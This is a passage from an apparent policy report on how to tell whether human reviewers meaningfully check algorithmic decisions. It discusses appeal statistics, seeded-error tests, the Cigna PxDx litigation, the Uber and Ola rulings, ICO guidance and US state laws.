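Appeal records are the easiest evidence to get, because the organisation already has them and outsiders can sometimes obtain them, but they are also the most likely to be misread.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, has the latest national figures. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. That rate covers only appealed refusals, so it does not show that about 80% of all refusals were wrong.

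But a patient with strong evidence and a determined doctor is more likely to appeal than one whose request was hopeless, so the people who appeal are not a random sample. The table shows two imaginary groups of 1,000 refusals in which, for simplicity, every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Group with few wrong refusals | Group with many wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 150 | 800 |
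| Appeals against wrong refusals | 93 | 93 |
| Correct refusals | 850 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 22 | 22 |
| Share of refusals that people appeal | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |
| Error rate of all refusals | 15% | 80% |

Both groups match KFF's figures. From those figures, we can calculate only that insurers reversed about 9.3% of all refusals on appeal (11.5% × 80.7%). Nobody tested the 88.5% that weren't appealed, so on the appeal data alone the error rate could be anything from about 9% to 98%.

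Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that each reversal corrected a mistake. KFF points out that the original refusal could have been reasonable if the first request lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds that insurers may reverse a refusal to protect the plan's public quality rating. A refusal they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the rating.

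The 2019 data allow a rare comparison between appeals and a random sample. Insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed that year, while HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of refusals in its June sample were of requests that met Medicare's rules. The two sources cover different sets of insurers and apply different standards, but these differences can hardly explain so large a gap. HHS OIG also estimated that 2.8% of refusals were of requests that met the rules and were reversed within three months. About four-fifths of the questionable refusals had therefore not been reversed by then, and a count of successful appeals would have missed them.

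Comparing overturn rates between services can be just as misleading. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals for skilled nursing facilities, and that insurers overturned 95% of those appealed. KFF gives an appeal rate of 36% and an overturn rate of 36% for long-term care hospitals, and 31% and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Insurers therefore reversed 17% of all refusals for nursing facilities and about 13% for each of the other two services, a much smaller gap than the overturn rates suggest.

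HHS OIG takes the 95% overturn rate as a sign that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and as a reason for concern about the refusals nobody appealed. That seems right. A rate that high justifies re-reviewing a random sample of the unappealed refusals to estimate how many were wrong, since the appeals data don't cover them.

Appeals also reveal only errors that hurt someone who can complain. People rarely appeal a benefit they should not have received, and a rejected job applicant may have nowhere to appeal. Later outcomes are incomplete too, since a lender learns whether the customers it accepted repaid their loans but not whether those it refused would have. And approving a loan that goes bad may still have been sensible given the evidence at the time.

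### Matching the test to the doubt

| What the log shows | Doubt it leaves | Test that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Very short reviews | Is the reviewer an expert who finds errors quickly? | Seeded errors mixed with correct test cases |
| An approval rate near 100% | Is the tool nearly always right? | Blind re-review of approvals and overrides |
| Long reviews but few overrides | Does the reviewer read the file and then defer? | Judgement before recommendation |
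| One name on thousands of decisions | Do colleagues check the files before that person signs? | Seeded errors placed where files enter the office |

The result of a test that uses planted errors depends heavily on where the error enters the process. If an auditor puts one straight into Anna's signing queue, it bypasses any colleague who normally corrects the files before they reach her. If she misses it, she fails a test that the office as a whole might have passed.

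An organisation that can run only one test should usually start with blind re-review. It measures the system's error rate, without which the approval rate means almost nothing, and the errors it finds can be used to build realistic seeded cases.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Most of these tests require someone to say which outputs are wrong, which is not always possible. For example, insurers had applied medical criteria stricter than Medicare's own, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. HHS OIG could not determine whether this was allowed because official guidance was too vague, so it asked the agency in charge to clarify the rules. It marked that recommendation as implemented in September 2023.

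One solution is to plant only indisputable errors, such as a medical report from another person's file or a birth date the tool misread. A reviewer who misses those is not checking the basics, although catching them doesn't prove good judgement on harder questions. For those, several specialists can decide the same files separately, and their answer can serve as the standard when nearly all of them agree. If they split, the organisation should report the split and not count either answer as an error.

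Another test works without knowing the correct decision. Two randomly chosen reviewers see each closed file. One is told that the tool recommends granting the benefit, and the other that it recommends refusing. If the recommendation had no influence, reviewers would confirm about half of the recommendations, even if they often disagreed with each other, because a reviewer inclined to grant would confirm a recommendation to grant and override one to refuse, and would be equally likely to see either. If they confirm 95%, the recommendation largely determines their decisions.

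This test would have worked for the Polish profiles, where no one had defined a correct result. It would not have shown whether counsellors had skipped the file or read it and deferred to the recommendation. Deferring might have been reasonable when a person was on the borderline between two profiles. Reviewers who see many of these files in a row will also soon notice that something is wrong with the tool, because half of the recommendations are deliberately reversed.

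## Have courts and regulators treated these signals as proof?

In the best-documented disputes, figures on how fast reviewers worked have prompted inquiries and helped a lawsuit survive an early challenge, but they have not yet proved a case. Courts and regulators usually have a few such figures and the organisation's own account of what its reviewers did, and rarely have results from seeded cases or blind re-reviews. One company lost without any figures on review speed, because it could not show that its reviewers had done much.

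### What the Cigna judge decided

Regulators and lawmakers treated the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each PxDx denial as a reason to ask questions. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) first made the figure public. State insurance commissioners and members of Congress then asked Cigna for information, and some called for an investigation, according to Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other states.

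In July 2023, Cigna members in California sued the company in a case called Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, using the same figure. They made three claims:

- Cigna owed them benefits it had refused to pay.
- Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and they alleged that an algorithm had decided instead.
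- Cigna had broken California's unfair competition law, because a state health law allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Cigna asked the court to dismiss all three. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The judge does not decide whether the claim is right, as Courthouse News explains.

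In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the first claim for all the plaintiffs and let the other two continue for some of them (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because, even on the plaintiffs' account, it was doctors who used the algorithm to deny insurance claims. Drozd rejected this argument, finding that even with the most deference the law allows, Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

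That part of the ruling depends on the wording of the plan, not on how long anyone took. Drozd brought up the 1.2 seconds when he turned to the state health law, writing that the doctors "allegedly" could not even oversee the algorithm at that speed. This is about as close as the ruling comes to treating review time as proof. Drozd was willing to infer from a very short time that there was no real oversight, but only on the assumption that the time was correct, so the inference fails if the evidence shows that the doctors spent much longer.

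### A bad review is not the same as a wrong denial

The claim for unpaid benefits failed because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms entitling them to the treatment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, pointed to a Cigna coverage policy that treats an ultrasound like hers as medically necessary for investigating suspected pelvic disease. Drozd said the policy is a set of guidelines Cigna uses to decide claims, not the plan itself. The plaintiffs came closest by alleging that the plan documents require Cigna to provide benefits for "covered health services", but Drozd found this too general.

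An insurer can therefore break a promise about who will review a claim without necessarily owing the patient any money. Drozd found that the plaintiffs could at least seek an order making Cigna change how it handles claims, without having to show that any particular denial was wrong. Review times are more useful in that kind of case than in one about unpaid bills.

Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, but for a different reason. Cigna denied using PxDx on their insurance claims, so Drozd looked at evidence on this point instead of assuming that the allegations were true. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that there were no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs replied that Cigna routinely hid its use of the algorithm, but they offered no evidence.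 Drozd found no genuine dispute that Cigna had handled their insurance claims some other way.

So even a damning average over 300,000 denials could not show what had happened to three particular people. Someone who suspects that a review was only a formality first has to establish that their own case went through it.

A denial letter can also hurt the recipient's case. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, said he learned about PxDx from the ProPublica article in 2023, but his complaint mentioned a 2016 denial letter that named PxDx. Drozd ruled that Rentsch's benefits and state-law claims were filed too late. His claim that Cigna had breached its ERISA duties survived because its time limit depended on what he actually knew, and receiving the letter did not establish that knowledge.

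### What Cigna disputes, and what happens next

The two sides set out their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed two months after the ruling. The plaintiffs accuse Cigna's doctors of "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims anyway. It says the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed the service was unnecessary. The filing contains no alternative average time.

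Cigna also told the court that Drozd had found nothing in the plans to prohibit a system like PxDx, which overstates the ruling. The pages Cigna cites deal with whether the plaintiffs had identified terms that entitled them to benefits, and on the next page Drozd rejected Cigna's view that a director's click was enough.

The evidence may settle some of this. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties are sharing this work with a similar class action against Cigna in Connecticut. The most useful records would show whether the 1.2 seconds covered all the directors' work on a claim or only a batch sign-off at the end.

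On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Cigna opposes a class action, arguing that the reasons for a denial vary between services and even between claims. The plaintiffs say that Cigna denied all the claims through one process, without individual decisions. The argument over rubber-stamping therefore also matters to whether the case should be a class action, because there is more reason to try the claims separately if the directors considered each one separately.

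Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to respond. The trial date is 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided how long Cigna's doctors spent on these claims, or how long would have been enough.

### Uber had to show what its reviewers did

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case involving drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the judgment, nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The drivers asked Uber for the personal data behind its decisions. A main question was whether the decisions were solely automated, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people extra rights to information about such decisions.

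Uber said that staff on its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that this was much more than a purely symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

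The drivers won because Uber couldn't demonstrate that its Kraków staff had looked into the cases carefully, even though it had the records and the staff. The court relied on this lack of evidence, not on review times or approval rates. It did not find that the staff had approved everything without looking, and they may have investigated carefully.

According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, a lower court accepted Uber's account of human review, but the appeal court overturned that decision. The courts disagreed about whether the rules on automated decisions still applied when Uber's reviewers were involved. An organisation that can describe its review process but can't document individual reviews might therefore persuade one court but not another.

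The appeal court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's summary of that case, the drivers wanted to see, among other things, their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. The court found that several automated processes on the two platforms, including fraud scoring, were automated decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain a decision. Eurofound also records another ruling against Uber in October 2023.

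The Uber ruling makes it risky for an employer to avoid keeping a detailed log just because it might reveal quick reviews. If the employer has to show that its reviewers did something meaningful, missing records count against it. With a log, it can at least try to explain a median review time of two minutes.

### A court that refused to infer rubber-stamping

US courts often presume that public officials did their job unless there is good evidence that they didn't. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), an asylum seeker challenged a one-line decision by a single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals. The member had decided more than 50 cases that day, or about one every ten minutes over nine hours. The federal appeals court in Boston held that this was not enough to show that the board had failed to review his case.

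The decision did not involve software, but the evidence was the same capacity calculation an auditor would make for a caseworker. The court was right that the evidence left room for doubt, since ten minutes might be enough for a simple appeal and staff may have prepared the file. A similar defence is harder to imagine for 1.2 seconds, and Cigna, as a private company, can't rely on a presumption that protects officials.

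The outcomes differed in large part because Uber had to prove that its review was real, whereas the asylum seeker had to prove that the board's was not. The same review times could therefore be enough for a challenger to win a case like Uber's but not one like the asylum seeker's.

### What the ICO asks for

The ICO's approach in the UK is closer to the Amsterdam court's. In a 2019 blog post, it distinguished meaningful reviews from rubber-stamped ones (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Its March 2026 draft guidance puts more weight on the reviewer's training and qualifications (Slaughter and May, *New ICO guidance on ADM*). The guidance also calls for clear records of how and when people were involved, which Leiu (2026) emphasises in *Automated decision-making*.

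Neither of these is a minimum number of seconds or a maximum approval rate. The ICO's older AI guidance does address approval rates, but it treats frequent agreement as a problem only if reviewers can't show that they genuinely assessed the outputs. An employer whose managers approve 99% of a tool's rejections would need to produce further evidence, such as which answers the managers opened, the reasons they gave or the results of a blind re-review.

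This seems a sensible division of labour. A fixed minimum of, say, two minutes would flag a manager who correctly rejects an applicant in five seconds for lacking a required lorry licence, and would miss one who leaves the application open while doing something else. Without a fixed minimum, though, employers have no clear figure to aim for, and inspectors have to judge each case on its facts.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, objects that organisations can escape rules of this kind by having a person press a button. The ICO doesn't count pressing a button as meaningful involvement, but an organisation makes the first judgement about its own reviewers. If it decides that their involvement is meaningful, it won't apply the safeguards for solely automated decisions, and the people affected may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

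Figures in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, suggest this concern is real. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, although the share was 10% among large firms. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. In a separate survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These are the organisations' own descriptions, so some of the reported checking may be as cursory as the hiring manager's glance at the reds.

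A similar test applies to the police and other law enforcement bodies. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the UK's Data Protection Act that Parliament rewrote in 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. But the provisions cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect that is adverse to the person, so they might not cover a wrong decision to release someone.

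The ICO's guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed in May 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) confirms that the guidance will inform that code. The law on meaningful involvement already applies, but the draft is only the regulator's proposed interpretation of it.

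### Laws that require a clinician's own judgement

Some US states now regulate the review itself. California's SB 1120 amended the section of the health law that the Cigna plaintiffs rely on, but it took effect on 1 January 2025, too late to apply to the 2022 denials. It bars AI tools and algorithms from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also let regulators inspect the tools.

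Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on medical-necessity grounds. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Neither law sets a minimum review time, but both make the signals in a log more useful as evidence. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. If an Arizona director did that today without having worked on the files earlier, the log would be close to direct evidence of a breach, even if all 50 denials were correct, because nobody can individually review 50 claims in ten seconds.

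California's list of what the clinician must consider also gives auditors a starting point for setting the reading-time floor. They normally have to argue about which documents a reviewer needed to read, but here they can work out how long it would take to read the provider's recommendation and the relevant history. The floor shows only whether the reviewer had time to read them. To test for independent judgement, an insurer would have to record the director's view before revealing the software's answer.

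These laws also face a challenge from ERISA, a federal law that overrides many state rules on employee benefit plans. Drozd's ruling offers them some support. He found that California's existing requirement for a clinician to decide could stand because it regulates insurance, which ERISA leaves to the states. Under that requirement, insurers could no longer offer cheaper cover in exchange for leaving these decisions to an unlicensed person or system. Arizona could make a similar argument, but the ruling concerns one California provision and does not bind Arizona courts.

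### What European logs will have to contain

The EU AI Act will make some of the evidence easier to obtain. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start when those in Article 14 do, which is December 2027 for recruitment tools.

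The logs may not show whether anyone checked the outputs. The Act lists particular things to record, including the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. For a recruitment tool, Article 12 more generally requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. A provider could read that as covering the tool's scores and errors but not when a manager opened an application. An employer that wants to be able to defend its reviews should ask, before buying the tool, for logs of both when a manager opens an application and when they make a decision.

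Six months is also a short time to keep them. The fall in caseworker Deepak's review time for complex files, from six minutes to one, stood out only because someone still had his figures from six months earlier. Legal disputes take much longer. Rentsch sued Cigna in July 2023, more than five years after the company denied his claim.

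## How can an organisation act on a flag without accusing the reviewer?

A manager can look into an 11-second review on the day it appears in the log, without the proof a court would need to rule against someone. Checking that the time was recorded correctly or having a few files decided again doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. The risk of accusing the reviewer comes mostly from how the manager describes the flag. "Anna's median review of a complex file took 11 seconds" reports what was logged. Anna and her colleagues will hear "Anna is rubber-stamping" as an accusation of misconduct, even though it strictly describes only the review.

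### Four claims and the evidence they need

People discussing a flag easily move from one claim to a stronger one. The four claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, with wording that a report on the caseworker Anna might use. The figures are again invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows a short time | Timestamps, and an explanation of what starts and stops the clock | "In October, the log recorded a median of 11 seconds between Reviewer 7 opening a complex file and approving the output." |
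| Nobody could have read the file in that time | Word counts, a generous reading speed, and checks for restarts, batch sign-off and reading elsewhere | "Reviewer 7 approved 1,100 complex files too quickly for even a very fast reader to read the essential text. We found no clock fault and no sign that Reviewer 7 read them elsewhere." |
| The review was formal-only | The reviewer's account, records of any earlier checking, and evidence that nobody examined the outputs | "Reviewer 7 approved most complex files in October without examining whether the output was right. No colleague had checked them first." |
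| The reviewer broke a duty | A rule that applied, proof that the reviewer knew it and could have followed it, and a fair hearing | "Reviewer 7 certified having read medical reports that Reviewer 7 had not opened, knew this was untrue, and had time to read them." |

An auditor who has shown that nobody could have read the whole file still has to find out whether the decision depended on the unread part. Even a reviewer who examined nothing may have been following a manager's orders.

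The Utah warrant study is a good model of careful wording. De Figueiredo and colleagues write that their analyses "suggest" that many approved warrants are "either not read carefully or not read in full". They make this claim about the warrants without alleging anything about any judge's motives, and they go on to consider the political, economic and logistical constraints on judges. Their stronger criticism is of the review process, which they write "has clearly failed" in some cases.

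A headline about "possible" or "alleged" rubber-stamping still suggests to readers that the review was only a formality. A journalist who has only caseloads and review times can report that the doctors had at most ten seconds per case, which is striking on its own, and then ask the company what the doctors did in that time.

### An order of inquiry

An organisation can save work and do less harm if it starts with the easiest checks and looks at its own part in the problem before questioning the reviewer.

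1. Check the log. Save a copy before the system deletes it, then find out what the clock measures and whether several people share the account.
2. Check the case mix. Compare the reviewer's figures with those for similar files, and ask who allocates them.
3. Check the working conditions, including caseloads, targets, staffing, training, and what happens to people who override the system.
4. Hear the reviewer.
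5. Test the review step with seeded cases, a blind re-review, or both.
6. Decide what to change, what to do about the affected cases, and whether anyone's conduct needs a separate inquiry.

The organisation can stop its inquiry as soon as it confirms an explanation for the flag. For example, if the log records only the last click of a long process, the organisation doesn't need to interview the reviewer about their speed.

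The organisation should talk to the reviewer before running tests with planted errors, because the reviewer often knows where the checking really happens and therefore where to plant them. The conversation could usefully open with, "The log shows about 11 seconds for most complex files. Can you show me how one reaches you and what you do with it?" Anna should see the figures beforehand, be able to bring a colleague or union representative, and know how the employer may use her answers.

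One drawback is that Anna will probably be more careful afterwards. If she then catches most of the seeded errors, the organisation learns that she can spot errors but not whether she did so in October. A re-review of her October decisions avoids this problem, since she can't change them.

Some cases need action before the sixth step. If the office is about to stop someone's benefit based on an 11-second review, it should hold that decision until someone has looked at the file.

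### Three explanations for Anna's figures

Anna approved 3,996 of 4,000 outputs in October and opened the evidence in only 3% of complex files. Suppose the review timer is accurate and her files are ordinary. When the auditor asks about working conditions, the auditor learns that three colleagues prepare every file in a separate program. Anna, the only one with authority to release payments, signs them off. She says that her colleagues compare each output with the documents and correct it before she sees it.

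The auditor can check this. The three colleagues worked 480 hours between them, which allows up to 7.2 minutes per file. Their program shows that they corrected 168 outputs, or 4.2%, close to the 5% error rate that specialists had measured six months earlier. The auditor then plants 40 errors where files enter the office, and the colleagues catch 33.

Anna didn't read the files, but the office did review them. The main fault is in the records, which credit the work to the wrong person. The office should log what the three colleagues do, and if its letters tell claimants that Anna reviewed their case, it should correct the letters.

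Now suppose there are no such colleagues. Anna says that in May her team leader gave her the queues of two people who had left and told her that the tool was reliable enough to trust, and emails confirm this. Her caseload left an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds per case across all her cases, including the easy ones. Specialists decide a random 300 of her October approvals again and find that 12 were wrong, which suggests about 160 wrong approvals that month, though allowing for chance the number could be from about 80 to 275. In nine of the 12, the error was obvious from a single document that Anna had not opened. She agrees that she had mostly stopped opening the documents.

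The office can now say that most of its complex files got only a formal review. It has much less reason to say that Anna broke a duty, because her team leader knew about the workload and had told her to trust the tool. The next questions are for the team leader and whoever decided not to replace the two people who left.

In a third version, which is worse for Anna, the office is fully staffed, her caseload is normal, and colleagues with similar files read them. She ticked a box for each file stating that she had read the medical evidence. She would then have a case to answer. Yet her review times, approval rate and caseload could be the same as in the earlier versions, if her colleagues' caseloads were as high as hers.

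### Four minutes a case at Cigna

Employers can also cause short review times by asking reviewers to work faster. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how the insurer measured the work of Debby Day, a medical director. Her bosses warned her about her speed in late 2020, when she had worked there for nearly 15 years. She decided cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Because the recommendations came from people, her story is evidence about workplace pressure, not automation bias.

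Cigna sent a monthly spreadsheet to more than 70 of its doctors, who could compare their output with their colleagues'. Each type of case had a "handle time", which in early 2022 was four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision and two to five for most drug requests. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as the maximum.

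The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked out a formula that fitted:

score = (cases decided × handle time) ÷ hours worked

The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said the calculation might be inaccurate but didn't say how.

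In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median for its doctors. If the 2022 handle times applied, a doctor who spent 160 hours a month on prior authorizations alone would need to decide 2,400 cases, at four minutes each, to score 100%. A score of 70% would require 1,680 cases, or one every 5 minutes 43 seconds, with no time for meetings.

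Day said she spent her time finding errors in the nurses' files. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the injury was to the patient's hip and the scan was necessary. Another had entered a mother's name as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day and another former director said people at Cigna used the phrase "click and close" for doctors' habit of copying the nurse's wording and moving on. A doctor who did that would have missed both errors.

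Day asked how Cigna measured the quality of decisions and how often appeals overturned them, but she said nobody would tell her. On a recorded call, her boss said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but she had to get her productivity up. Human resources acknowledged her attention to detail but cited "metrics in place that he must hold everyone to".

Cigna disputes much of this. It calls Day a disgruntled former employee, forbids its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation, and says it mainly used the spreadsheet to plan staffing. It also says a doctor couldn't save time by denying requests, because a denial needs a deeper review and a letter. Day and another former director said denials were faster because the nurse had already written the text. Cigna could check which is faster by comparing the times for denials and approvals in its own log.

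The emails, the recording and the improvement plan are strong evidence that Cigna pressed Day to work faster. They don't show how many wrong denials resulted, and neither Day nor the reporters had a measured error rate. But as a way to find formal-only review, the score clearly picked out the wrong people. It drew attention to a slow doctor who said she was catching mistakes, while doctors who scored over 100% looked like the best performers. Some of those doctors may have been excellent, but without a measure of quality, Cigna's managers couldn't tell from the score.

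Walgreens, the US pharmacy chain, dropped speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022 after some people alleged that it could lead to dangerous mistakes.

### Making agreement the easier choice

The design of a form can push reviewers towards approval even without a target. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action its staff should consider next. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. It reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from accepting recommendations because it is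 easier.

Suppose an official gets 100 recommendations a day, 10 of them unsuitable, and each rejection takes three minutes to explain. Rejecting all 10 would add half an hour of work that accepting them would avoid. A low rejection rate would then partly reflect the official's wish to save that time.

In the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its rules each year.

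These safeguards are useful, but each has a limit. An office with no target for accepting recommendations can still have one for clearing cases. Entering an action in another system can give staff a second chance to notice a mistake, but they may do it without rechecking the case. The yearly check, as described, covers the data and rules, but not whether officials examine the recommendations.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC when deciding whether the department could withhold documents, but it was not deciding whether the human review was meaningful. Privacy International raised that question with the ICO in August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may be solely automated.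 *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, October 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still described the tool as opaque.

Someone would have to decide a sample of accepted cases again to establish whether officials accept bad recommendations, because the form's design doesn't prove that they do. But the Home Office could remove one reason for suspicion by making it as easy to reject a recommendation as to accept it. Requiring a written reason for every acceptance would probably produce a lot of pasted text. Asking for a short reason in a random tenth of cases, whatever the official chose, might work better. The Home Office could still collect reasons for rejections where the developers need them to correct the rules.

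### When reviewers know what the log counts

Setting a minimum review time may not make reviews more thorough. A seven-minute target for colonoscopies did not lead doctors to find more polyps. In an office, the easiest way to meet a two-minute minimum is to open a file and answer email until the time has passed. Signs of this include a cluster of approvals at 2:01 or 2:02 and several files open at once.

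Software can enforce a minimum review time by disabling the approve button until a timer runs out. This removes the reward for hurrying, and some reviewers will use the time to read. But a two-minute timer on 400 cases takes up more than 13 hours, much of it on files that needed 20 seconds, and leaves less time for the difficult ones. An auditor can also no longer tell from the review times who would have clicked after six seconds.

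A target for overrides can make decisions worse. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer approves everything unread. If the employer then sets a maximum approval rate of 97%, the reviewer can meet it by overriding 30 outputs at random. On average, 1.5 of those outputs would be wrong and 28.5 right, so the number of wrong final decisions would rise from 50 to 77.

It is safer to treat these figures as reasons to look at files than to reward or penalise reviewers for them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight instead. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should act as the reviewer. For example, a team leader with a backlog target shouldn't review outputs whose approval would help meet it.

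### The objection to watching reviewers

The data an auditor needs to detect formal-only review can also be used to watch employees. A log that shows when Anna opened a medical report also shows when she took a break. Mitchell and colleagues call this workplace surveillance and warn that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. They leave open how best to balance that risk against the benefit.

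Cigna's spreadsheet shows how a tool's purpose can shift. Cigna told the reporters that it didn't use the spreadsheet to evaluate doctors, then said that managers might use it to discuss a doctor who was a significant outlier. In a 2019 email, Day's boss had listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna says it did not tie pay to denials or handle times.

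The simplest safeguard is to report figures only for teams, split by type of case. That is enough to find a bad form, an impossible caseload or a whole team that has stopped checking, but it can miss a single reviewer. If nine people with equal caseloads override 4% of outputs and a tenth with the same caseload overrides none, the team's rate is 3.6%, and nobody would notice the difference. An organisation that needs to find the tenth person can give analysts code numbers instead of names. Someone outside the line of management can then match a code to a name, but only after the log and case-mix checks have failed to explain the flag.

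The organisation also needs written limits on how it uses review records. These could state that managers may not use review times to set pay, rank staff or decide redundancies, and that the organisation will use an individual's records in a disciplinary case only in circumstances it has listed beforehand. Promising never to use them in such a case would be dishonest, because no employer would ignore a log that showed someone faking reviews. Staff should be able to see their own data and know when the employer will delete it. Keeping records for longer makes a decline like Deepak's easier to detect, but also gives managers more data to misuse.

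Consulting reviewers before monitoring starts is fairer to them and improves the data. Reviewers know, for example, whether the system logs them out at lunch or whether everyone reads the scans on a second screen. If they expect managers to use the figures against them, they have less reason to mention these details, or to admit later that they had stopped reading.

### Who answers for the signature?

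So far, the employer has received most of the blame. The opposing view is that a professional who signs a decision personally certifies it. Many US states require a doctor to make the final decision on a denial because the consequences for patients are serious. That requirement doesn't protect patients if a doctor can sign unread files and use a target as an excuse. The foreclosure affidavits raised the same problem, because the signers swore that they knew the facts.

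Professionals who must sign off on decisions have some power, because the work stops if enough of them refuse. Day kept to her own pace throughout her improvement plan, so the pressure didn't make careful review impossible. But she faced the threat of dismissal, became depressed, took months of leave and retired in 2022. It seems unfair to expect every reviewer to go through that, but a professional can reasonably be expected to do something less, such as telling a manager in writing that the caseload leaves no time to read the files.

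If an organisation blames only "the system", nobody may be answerable. A doctor who reviews claims for an insurer can blame the target, and the manager who set the target can say the doctor made the decision. The patient may not know who the doctor was, since the identities and qualifications of insurers' medical directors remain largely hidden, according to ProPublica. One way to keep people answerable is to name a manager who is responsible for the review step, including its staffing and the accuracy of what the organisation tells people about it. The reviewer then answers for what they signed, and the manager answers for whether a proper review was possible.

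Regulators can hold an organisation to account without blaming individual staff. HealthLeaders reports that the US Labor Department is investigating how insurers use and supervise doctors who repeatedly deny mental health coverage. The Dutch data protection authority wrote its guidance *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) as a tool for designing and implementing human intervention, which is mostly the organisation's job.

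### When a flag justifies a disciplinary or legal inquiry

A short median review time or a long run of approvals isn't enough to start disciplinary proceedings. There should be evidence about the person's conduct, for example that the reviewer:

- certified reading documents that they never opened
- hid the lack of review, perhaps with a script that clicked "approve" or by padding the times
- carried on after the employer had given them time, training and a clear warning
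- gained from the approvals, or skipped the files of a particular group of people.

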